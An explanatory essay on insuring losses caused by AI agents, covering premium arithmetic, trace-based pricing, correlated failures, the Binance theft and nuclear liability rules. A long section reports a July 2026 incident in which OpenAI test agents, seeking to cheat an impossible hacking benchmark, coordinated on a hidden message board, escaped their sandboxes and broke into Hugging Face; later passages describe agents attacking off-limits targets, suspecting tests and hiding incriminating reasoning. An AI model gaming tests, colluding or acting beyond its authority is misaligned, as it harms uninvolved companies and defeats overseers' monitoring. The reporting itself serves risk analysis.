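To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Suppose that each year 2 in 100 small businesses lose $10,000 because their invoice-paying agent makes a bad payment. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 per business. The insurer adds $40 for running costs and $60 as a margin for profit and bad years, so the premium is $300.

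After running costs, each customer contributes $260 toward claims. Whether that is enough depends heavily on the number of customers, even if the price is exactly right.

| Customers | Expected claims a year | Claims the premiums can pay | Chance of more claims than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 32 percent |
| 1,000 | 20 | 26 | 8 percent |
| 10,000 | 200 | 260 | Less than 0.01 percent |

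The table assumes that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely, and that customers stay just as careful after they buy the policy. An owner who finds her agent's approval requests annoying might switch them off once an insurer pays for the mistakes. If that doubles the risk to 4 percent, the insurer expects to pay $400 in claims for every $300 premium. Insurers usually respond with a deductible, where the customer pays the first part of any loss, and with conditions, such as keeping the approval requests on.

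A flat price causes another problem if some customers are riskier than others. Suppose half the businesses let their agents pay only saved suppliers and have a 1 percent risk, while the other half allow any payee and have a 3 percent risk. The careful half would pay $300 for cover worth $100 and might well drop out. The remaining customers would cost $340 each in claims and running costs, so the insurer would have to raise its price.

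### Pricing an agent from its record

An insurer could avoid this by basing its charges on what each agent does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method based on traces, the step-by-step logs of an agent's actions.

The method sorts the actions into types, such as reading a file, sending a message, moving money or deleting data. It then scores each action on several features, including how much it could affect and how uncertain the result is. It multiplies this score by how hard the action is to undo, so an agent that only reads files scores zero however long it works. Finally, it combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a probability of a claim, p.

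The customer's assets and the type of task determine the size of the loss, S. With a deductible D, a coverage limit C, and a share ρ of the remaining loss that the customer keeps, the expected claim is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here v discounts the claim for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss. For example, if S is $10,000, D is $1,000 and C is $5,000, the insurer pays at most $5,000. If p is 2 percent, the cause is not in doubt and the customer bears no further share of the loss, the expected claim is $100.

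The paper tests the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a flat price for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the trace and the customer. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms got a subsidy of up to $55,000.

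No one would pay an extra $17,000 to insure a single routine task, so these dollar figures are best used only to compare methods. Even that comparison is biased toward the new method. No insurer has a history of claims for agents, so the "correct" losses come from the paper's own rules. The trace-based price uses the same information as those rules, so it should come close to the losses they produce. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels without changes, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

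In a test on 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The traces therefore provide a useful but fairly weak signal of failure.

The traces may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. The paper simulated a rule on the 1,000 real traces that sent a task for review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost. The rule cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent and sent 18.8 percent of tasks for review, compared with 51.3 percent for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same protection. However, the paper assumes how much each review helps, and a tired human reviewer might help much less.

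Even with accurate prices, the paper's simulated insurer had a solvency rate below 5 percent until the prices included a charge for the very worst losses. The largest charge raised solvency to about 80 percent, but fewer customers bought cover.

The method also needs an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions, because the insurer has to compare each trace with similar past ones. It could work for an agent that only pays invoices, but not for a general assistant that might do anything on its user's computer.

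### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

Insurance can also cover a single task. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard in April. The standard sets rules for holding and releasing the money when someone hires an agent.

For a task such as writing a report, the customer risks only the fee. The customer pays it into escrow, where a third party holds it until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreed terms. If the work doesn't meet them, the customer gets the fee back.

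Escrow isn't enough when the agent has to handle the customer's own money before anyone can check the result. In the paper's example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. An underwriter, which agrees to bear the risk, charges Andy a 20-cent premium. It also requires the agent's provider to put up $1 as collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent loses the money. In the table, the policy is assumed to cover the full $10.

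| | The exchange succeeds | The agent loses the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Pays the $2 fee and the 20-cent premium | Gets back the $10 and the fee, and is out 20 cents |
| Agent's provider | Earns $2 and gets its $1 back | Earns nothing and loses $1 |
| Underwriter | Earns 20 cents | Pays $9 and keeps the premium, for a loss of $8.80 |

At that price, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2 percent of such jobs fail. The collateral gives the provider a reason to prevent failures, much as the 2015 liability shift gave shops a reason to buy chip terminals. If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel or go ahead without cover.

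The paper simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. When the underwriter knew the true risks and charged only the expected loss, customers insured 44.6 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by 61 percent. The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. This was probably bad luck, since it should have broken even on average, but an insurer that charges no margin has no buffer against unusually high claims. When the underwriter charged double the expected loss, customers insured only 12.6 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 percent.

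These reductions exaggerate the benefit to customers because they leave out the premiums. The most popular policies were also the most dangerous for the underwriter. When it failed to recognize any of the risk, it charged too little, customers insured 82 percent of jobs, and it ended $67,483 in debt. The simulation let it keep paying claims after its money ran out, which a real insurer couldn't do.

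Hua and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, and they think estimating risk is harder than moving the money. The standard also needs an evaluator who can tell whether a job succeeded. A bank receipt can show that a currency exchange went through, but not whether a hotel is near enough to the beach.

### What insurers cover and exclude

The insurance industry is still working out how to treat agents. In their July report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that as of March more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent," meaning it came from older policies, such as cyber and professional liability cover, that don't mention AI. Insurers haven't charged for that risk, and customers can't be sure a claim would succeed.

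Insurers have begun to exclude AI from those policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These policies cover a business when someone sues it over an injury or damaged property, among other things. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed AI exclusions of their own, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms.

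The standard wording defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. The definition includes both a program that drafts a newsletter and an agent that moves money, although the agent can do far more damage. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a large reinsurer, expects businesses to start buying back the cover they have lost.

Companies can already buy some insurance against AI losses. A few specialist insurers add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell separate policies that cover invented answers, leaked data, copyright claims and damage to a firm's reputation. The highest limits are about $50 million. Trout and colleagues say that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much cover, and that today's policies are expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

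They want insurers to reward customers whose agents meet a recognized standard, and perhaps eventually to require one. One candidate is AIUC-1, which requires specific safeguards and quarterly tests by outsiders. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company maintains the standard and employs the report's lead author, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

Anesthesiology is a good precedent for linking insurance to safer practice. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers began sharing their claims records with anesthesiologists, who used them to write safety guidelines. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who followed the guidelines. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances presumably helped too.

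Agents change much faster than anesthesia. The length of the tasks they can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so last year's insurance claims involve a very different product. The report therefore suggests setting premiums partly from test results. These would be a better basis than old claims, but they depend on the attacker used in the test. A premium tied directly to Claude Opus 5's score in Anthropic's coding tests would have risen more than thirtyfold when the stronger attacker was introduced.

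It is unclear even whether the overall risk is rising or falling. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that AI incidents fell by about 80 percent relative to usage between 2023 and 2025, although the data are noisy. But the largest claims have grown. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honor. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

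### One flaw, many claims

Many of the invoice insurer's 10,000 customers probably use the same model, so they could have losses at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. The insurer looked very safe because the example treated its customers' losses as independent.

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year that thieves find a flaw in the shared model and take $10,000 from every customer. The expected loss per customer rises from $200 to $298, so the insurer might raise its premium to $400. It would then collect $4 million a year, but would owe $100 million in claims if thieves found the flaw. With ten times as many customers, both amounts would be ten times as large.

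Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains however many customers join. If q is the chance of the shared failure, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss in an ordinary year)².

In this example, the standard deviation can't fall below about $975 per customer. Without the shared flaw, it would be $140 with 100 customers and $14 with 10,000.

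Spreading customers evenly over three models with unrelated flaws would lower the $975 to about $563. But the models might share flaws, since Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had worked on many models. Agents that act together, as they did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, could also cause many losses at once.

In practice, a flaw would rarely affect every customer. Some agents would never be attacked, and a developer can repair all copies of its model at once, which nobody can do for ten thousand separate bookkeepers. The size of the loss would depend largely on how quickly the developer repaired the flaw compared with how quickly thieves exploited it.

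Insurers can protect themselves by capping their total payout or by buying reinsurance, which passes part of the loss to another insurer. Governments have backed insurance for some risks too large for these measures, such as nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the model's supplier. This would keep insurers solvent but could leave customers with very little cover. If hidden text causes an agent to pay a thief, the insurer could blame the model's known weakness to prompt injection, while the customer could blame the agent's setup. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that, without good technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the setup caused a loss.

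### The Binance theft

A fund that easily covers ordinary losses can still be far too small for the largest one. On October 29, 2026, hackers began taking about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and took most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blames a North Korean state unit called TraderTraitor.

Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft provides little evidence of how well AI can hack, but it shows that a company's own AI tools can give thieves another way in.

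According to The Korea Times' *Binance's $6.3 bil. hack* (2026), Binance had prepared for a theft by setting up its Secure Asset Fund for Users in July 2018, and the fund held about $1 billion in bitcoin. Ordinary insurance would probably have helped little, because traditional crime policies generally don't cover cryptocurrency, and cyber policies usually exclude stolen funds unless the customer buys extra cover.

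The $1 billion fund could have covered about 50 average crypto thefts in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026), thieves stole $2.9 billion from the whole crypto industry that year in almost 150 attacks, an average of about $19 million each. But the fund was less than a sixth of what hackers took from Binance in October 2026.

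Binance promised to cover the loss itself and set aside about $6.34 billion of company money. By November 1 it had replaced 95 percent of the stolen tokens, and Brooks (2026), in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, reported in December that Binance had reimbursed its users. Its SAFU fund paid only a small part of this. Stone (2026), in *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack*, reports that 7,499 bitcoin, about half the fund's holdings, left the fund on October 31. At early November prices, they were worth roughly $580 million, or 9 percent of the amount stolen.

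Users got their money back mainly because Binance was rich. A smaller exchange with a fund of the same relative size might have gone bankrupt. Keeping the fund in bitcoin added to the danger, because a large theft can push down crypto prices just when the exchange needs the money. Prices fell the day after the theft. Binance has promised to restore the fund to about $1 billion, but in early December it held about $500 million.

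### Payments that nobody can reverse

The $6.3 billion is the value of everything the theft affected, and the final loss may be much smaller. EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026) reports that the total includes about $3 billion in frozen assets. If Binance recovered all the frozen assets, it would still have lost about $3.3 billion, more than three times what the fund held.

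Much of the frozen money was in stablecoins, whose issuers can block particular tokens. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* that Circle froze $823 million and Tether more than $1.5 billion. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs said the two had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

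Freezing the tokens stops the thieves from spending them but doesn't return them to Binance. Recovering more of the money may take tracing and legal action, and investigators have to find the money at an exchange before the thieves move it. The FBI saw the hackers converting stolen assets into ether, a cryptocurrency with no issuer to freeze it.

Card payments are much easier to undo than Binance's token transfers. A chargeback doesn't require catching the thief, because everyone who handled the payment has agreed in advance to return the money. Binance had no such agreement with whoever received its tokens.

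This difference affects the price of insurance. Suppose the agents in the first example paid by card and their owners recovered 70 percent of each $10,000 loss through returns and chargebacks. The insurer would then expect to pay $60 per customer instead of $200. Some of the saving would come at the expense of merchants, who might need more insurance themselves. If the agents paid in a cryptocurrency that nobody could freeze, the insurer would have to plan on recovering almost nothing.

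An insurer could therefore require agents to use reversible payments where possible and to wait before making large transfers that can't be reversed. Most of the Binance theft took about 20 minutes, so even a one-hour delay would be three times as long. The delay would inconvenience honest customers, and it would work only if an intruder who controlled the agent could not switch it off.

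## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a test, and they were looking for a way to cheat on it. No thief was directing them, whereas the Binance thieves were people who set out to steal money.

### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Starting July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It put each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep it away from the internet and the other agents.

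Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and many with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on July 8, one agent began leaving messages for the others in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly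 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed METR's count of the agents that joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without using the flaws. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the program to check. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 seemed to be seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, but the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

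The agents got in by using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and exploiting previously unknown flaws in the company's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Along the way, they took over a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in a stranger's account at another company.

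METR's account has limits. Its investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the software store crashed it, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the flaw involved, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on July 7. It now says that,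 with hindsight, some of these early signs should have led it to act sooner.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on July 20, after an alert about its internal systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the monitoring inadequate because OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. A card issuer, by contrast, checks each payment before approving it.

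### How many agents fail at once

Card fraud is fairly predictable because most frauds have little to do with each other. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents for a week, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious failure. If they fail independently, the company should expect one failure. It might see none or three, but 100 is practically impossible.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents share a flaw that has a 0.1 percent chance of making them all fail that week. The expected number of failures is still 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, but because the failures are perfectly correlated, the company will see either none or 1,000.

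| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a week | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Chance of 10 or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 100 or more | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

A clean record is also much less reassuring when failures share a cause. If failures were independent and happened at this rate, the company would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of ten weeks without one, so ten quiet weeks would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. With a shared cause, it would have a 99 percent chance of ten quiet weeks even if the risk was as high as it feared.

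About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and many had impossible tasks. The agents also influenced each other. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Participation was about 20 percent until one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and then it quickly rose above 90 percent.

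OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover attacking a real company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical."

Influence like this makes failures more common and also makes them happen together. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way into another company, and 90 percent of the others follow as soon as one does. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one agent finds a way in, and about 900 agents then take part. The expected number of failures rises from 1 to about 570. If the company could stop the agents from communicating, the expected number would fall back to 1.

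### The break-in and the five questions

Judged by the five questions used for card fraud, the break-in was a very different kind of loss.

The break-in had no built-in limit like the spending limit on a stolen card. The agents' access kept growing, and in less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control over several groups of servers.

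Hugging Face could reverse only some of the damage. It could cancel stolen credentials, and a change that the agents proposed to its source code never took effect. But once private data has appeared in a public dataset, it is hard to be sure that nobody else has a copy.

The failures were linked, and nobody had measured a rate beforehand that could have been used to estimate the expected loss. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the runs that produced the research model. It could have counted these cases earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. A log would help with common, minor failures,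 but the estimated rate of an event that has happened once would still be very uncertain.

Hugging Face bore the harm, although it had no part in the test. It could have prevented some of the harm, since the agents exploited flaws in its software. But OpenAI chose to run the test with some safeguards off, and only OpenAI could have stopped it in June. A shop that accepts cards gets more sales in return for bearing some fraud, and the card network's rules set which losses it bears. Hugging Face got nothing from the test, and no such rules covered its losses.

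The break-in also happened without any outsider attacking the agents. The earlier formula for expected losses multiplies the number of attacks an agent meets by the share that succeed and the average loss from each success, so it would have given an expected loss of zero. A developer has to estimate the risk from its own agents separately, and prompt injection tests are of little use for that.

### Pauses and containment

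OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on July 20, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted that run on August 28.

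During the pause, OpenAI worked on isolating its research systems from the internet, so that an agent could no longer get out by breaking into just one shared service. It also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI says in its technical report that technical controls now stop high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. The only exception is a restricted service that provides stored copies of online material. In August, OpenAI was also developing central tools to halt tests anywhere in the company by type of agent or task. An Astra model must now pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before staff can use it.

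Under the European card rules, a bank can keep skipping identity checks until its measured fraud rate has been above a ceiling for two quarters. That is sensible when each fraud is small and the bank can fix the problem afterwards. An AI developer that waited for a high measured rate of break-ins would already have harmed many companies, so it needs evidence from tests that the model must pass before anyone uses it.

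OpenAI also accepted the continuing cost of monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for this. The spending resembles what a bank spends on fraud prevention, but the pauses have no close equivalent in card payments. After thieves took tens of millions of card numbers from Target and Home Depot, the card networks kept approving purchases.

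### Was it a contained warning?

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot," and one can reasonably argue that it did limited harm and left everyone better prepared. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the agents out. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model. The payment industry has also learned from breaches. American stores and banks moved to chip cards after the big thefts of card numbers.

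OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further, saying that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time "would have prevented" the incident. The technical report says only that those safeguards would have detected it.

The evidence comes from experiments OpenAI ran afterwards, some of which it calls preliminary. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards from METR's investigation, but METR thought OpenAI's filters against hacking would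 probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The claim is plausible, and good news for customers. It is less comforting for outsiders like Hugging Face, because OpenAI had left these protections off to find out what its models could do. Growth in the number of agents can also cancel out even a hundredfold improvement. In the example with 1,000 agents, such an improvement would cut the chance that at least one finds a way in from 63 percent to 1 percent. With 100,000 agents, the chance would be back at 63 percent.

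Newer models behave better in similar tests. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the real task in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on traps like this one, though it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

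The zero result provides limited evidence about other situations, because the test used two planted services and unusually difficult hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI says the result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in the real world.

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute supports that caution. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation that seemed to have internet access. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but 2 in 500 is still a high rate for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents.

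Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior. The real risk is lower than these results suggest if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, but could be higher if it behaves well in other tests because it recognizes them as tests.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get." That may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and monitoring of agents. But METR was able to reconstruct the attack largely because the agents wrote down their plans. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

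## Nuclear liability and losses too large to pool

The July 2026 break-in did limited harm. If a company spread the cost of the break-in over every task its agents performed that year, the cost per task would be tiny. That average can be badly wrong if it leaves out disasters so rare that none has happened yet. The nuclear power industry has had to plan for such disasters since the 1950s, and several proposals for AI borrow its rules.

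### A good record and a large risk

Suppose AI agents perform ten billion tasks a year. One task in 10,000 loses $100, which costs an average of 1 cent per task, or $100 million a year. One task in a trillion causes a $100 billion disaster, which adds an average of 10 cents per task, or $1 billion a year. Such disasters therefore account for about 91% of the expected loss.

The disaster happens about once a century on average, so there is a 90 percent chance of going ten years without it. In those ten years the agents would complete 100 billion tasks. Dividing the losses by the tasks would give almost exactly 1 cent per task, but the true expected loss is 11 cents. An insurer that charged 2 cents per task would make $100 million a year and save $1 billion over those ten years, while facing a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion claim.

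Under the 3/n rule used earlier for OpenAI's email tests, the disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 billion even after 100 billion tasks without a disaster. If each disaster cost $100 billion, the expected loss at that rate would be $3 per task.

Real losses vary in size, and the average depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Card fraud losses stop at the card's limit. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large losses are common enough to make up most of the total. In this invented example, a loss ten times larger is only five times rarer.

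| Size of loss | How often it happens | What it adds to the average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 task in 10,000 | 1 cent |
| $1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 cents |
| $10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 4 cents |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1.25 million | 8 cents |
| $1 million | 1 in 6.25 million | 16 cents |
| $10 million | 1 in 31 million | 32 cents |
| $100 million | 1 in 156 million | 64 cents |
| $1 billion | 1 in 781 million | $1.28 |

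As a company collects more data, its estimate of the average loss grows instead of becoming more precise. After a million tasks, it would expect to have had at least one loss of each of the first three sizes, and would estimate the average at about 7 cents. After a billion tasks, it would expect to have had losses of all eight sizes, and would estimate the average at about $2.55.

The standard formula for this pattern is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss. If α is 1 or less, as in the table, where it is about 0.7, the theoretical average is infinite and the average of observed losses never settles on a value. If α is between 1 and 2, the theoretical average is finite, but a single new loss can still change the estimate a lot. The true average is always finite because no real loss can exceed everything people own, but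 this does little to help a company that has never seen a loss anywhere near that maximum.

Nobody knows which pattern agents' losses follow. Cryptocurrency theft looks heavy-tailed, since the October 2026 theft from Binance was more than twice the industry's total theft losses in 2025.

### Could people abandon cards?

Card payments also carry a risk of disaster that the fraud rate doesn't measure. In *The efficiency and integrity of payment card systems*, Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2012) asked whether one huge data breach, or several in quick succession, could make large numbers of people stop using cards. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Banks of Chicago and Philadelphia had interviewed 17 people or groups from card networks, banks, merchants and other firms in 2009. The study describes the probability of such an outcome as quite low but not zero.

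The danger comes from network effects. A card is more useful when more shops take it, and a shop gains more from taking cards when more customers carry them. This protects cards from a small scare, because a nervous shopper still finds that nearly every shop accepts them. After a large enough scare, the same effect could work in reverse. Some customers would stop using their cards, some shops would stop paying for terminals, and cards would become less useful to everyone else. Other payment systems would suddenly have to handle many more transactions, and the customers might never return to cards.

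The evidence on how people react is mixed. In 2008 thieves broke into the payment processor RBS WorldPay and used stolen payroll cards to take $9 million from cash machines in one day. In a survey soon afterwards, 59 percent of respondents said security worries had changed how they shopped or paid online. But another study that Cheney and colleagues cite found that identity theft led people to make more payments by both credit card and cash.

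The later thefts of tens of millions of card numbers from Target and Home Depot did not drive customers away either. Zero-liability promises probably helped, since a cardholder who expects a refund has less reason to panic. These cases are good evidence about breaches of that size, but much weaker evidence about a breach ten times as large or one that also stopped the refunds.

### A firm can't pay more than it owns

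Making firms pay for the harm they cause normally gives them a reason to prevent it. That reason weakens once the harm exceeds what they own.

Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $50 million a year is well worth having. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year. If it cares only about money, it will skip the safeguard.

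The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in the 1980s as the judgment-proof problem. A firm with assets W will choose its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x) × min(L, W), where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the harm. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x) × L. Once L is larger than W, the firm has the same financial incentive to take care whether the harm is twice its assets or a thousand times.

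*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. Compulsory insurance can correct it. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, an insurer charging the expected loss would ask for $100 million a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But the insurer has to be able to tell whether the safeguard works, and nobody sells that much cover; Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion.

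A $20 billion bill would not bankrupt Google or Microsoft. Smaller developers looked more fragile, although the valuations in Trout's article, such as about $60 billion for Anthropic in early 2025, are now far out of date. Trout concluded that the judgment-proof problem was not the AI industry's worst distortion, and worries more about the race for market share and a selection effect in which the developers that most underestimate the risks get ahead.

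A large enough disaster could leave even a trillion-dollar company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. If an accident killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $10 trillion. Damages also cannot compensate the people who died. A chargeback can return an $80 payment to the cardholder, but damages for a death go to the victim's relatives.

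### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a loss

In the 1950s, American electric utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident records on which to base premiums. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs to the end of 2065.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Each plant's owner must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for the site. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, including one that no longer operates, share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can raise that limit to about $166 million.

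The two layers together provide about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. The table shows what would happen after three accidents, each involving one reactor.

| Harm to the public | Site's insurer pays | Owners pay, per reactor | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $166 million | About $34 billion |

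Congress has committed to deciding whether victims need more money, but it has not promised to pay. As the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, the law doesn't specify where the extra money would come from. Victims might also have to wait for money from the second layer, because each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

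In return for the cap, owners accept liability for harm to the public even if a supplier caused the accident, and they must waive most legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the utility, the reactor's designer or the maker of a valve was at fault.

The second layer also makes every owner pay for other owners' accidents, which gives them a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects plants and shares safety advice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute forced out the utility's chief executive by taking those warnings to the board and the regulator.

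Claims have never reached the second layer. Three Mile Island produced the largest claims so far, about $71 million including legal costs. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash and asked them to return what they didn't use, which came to several thousand dollars.

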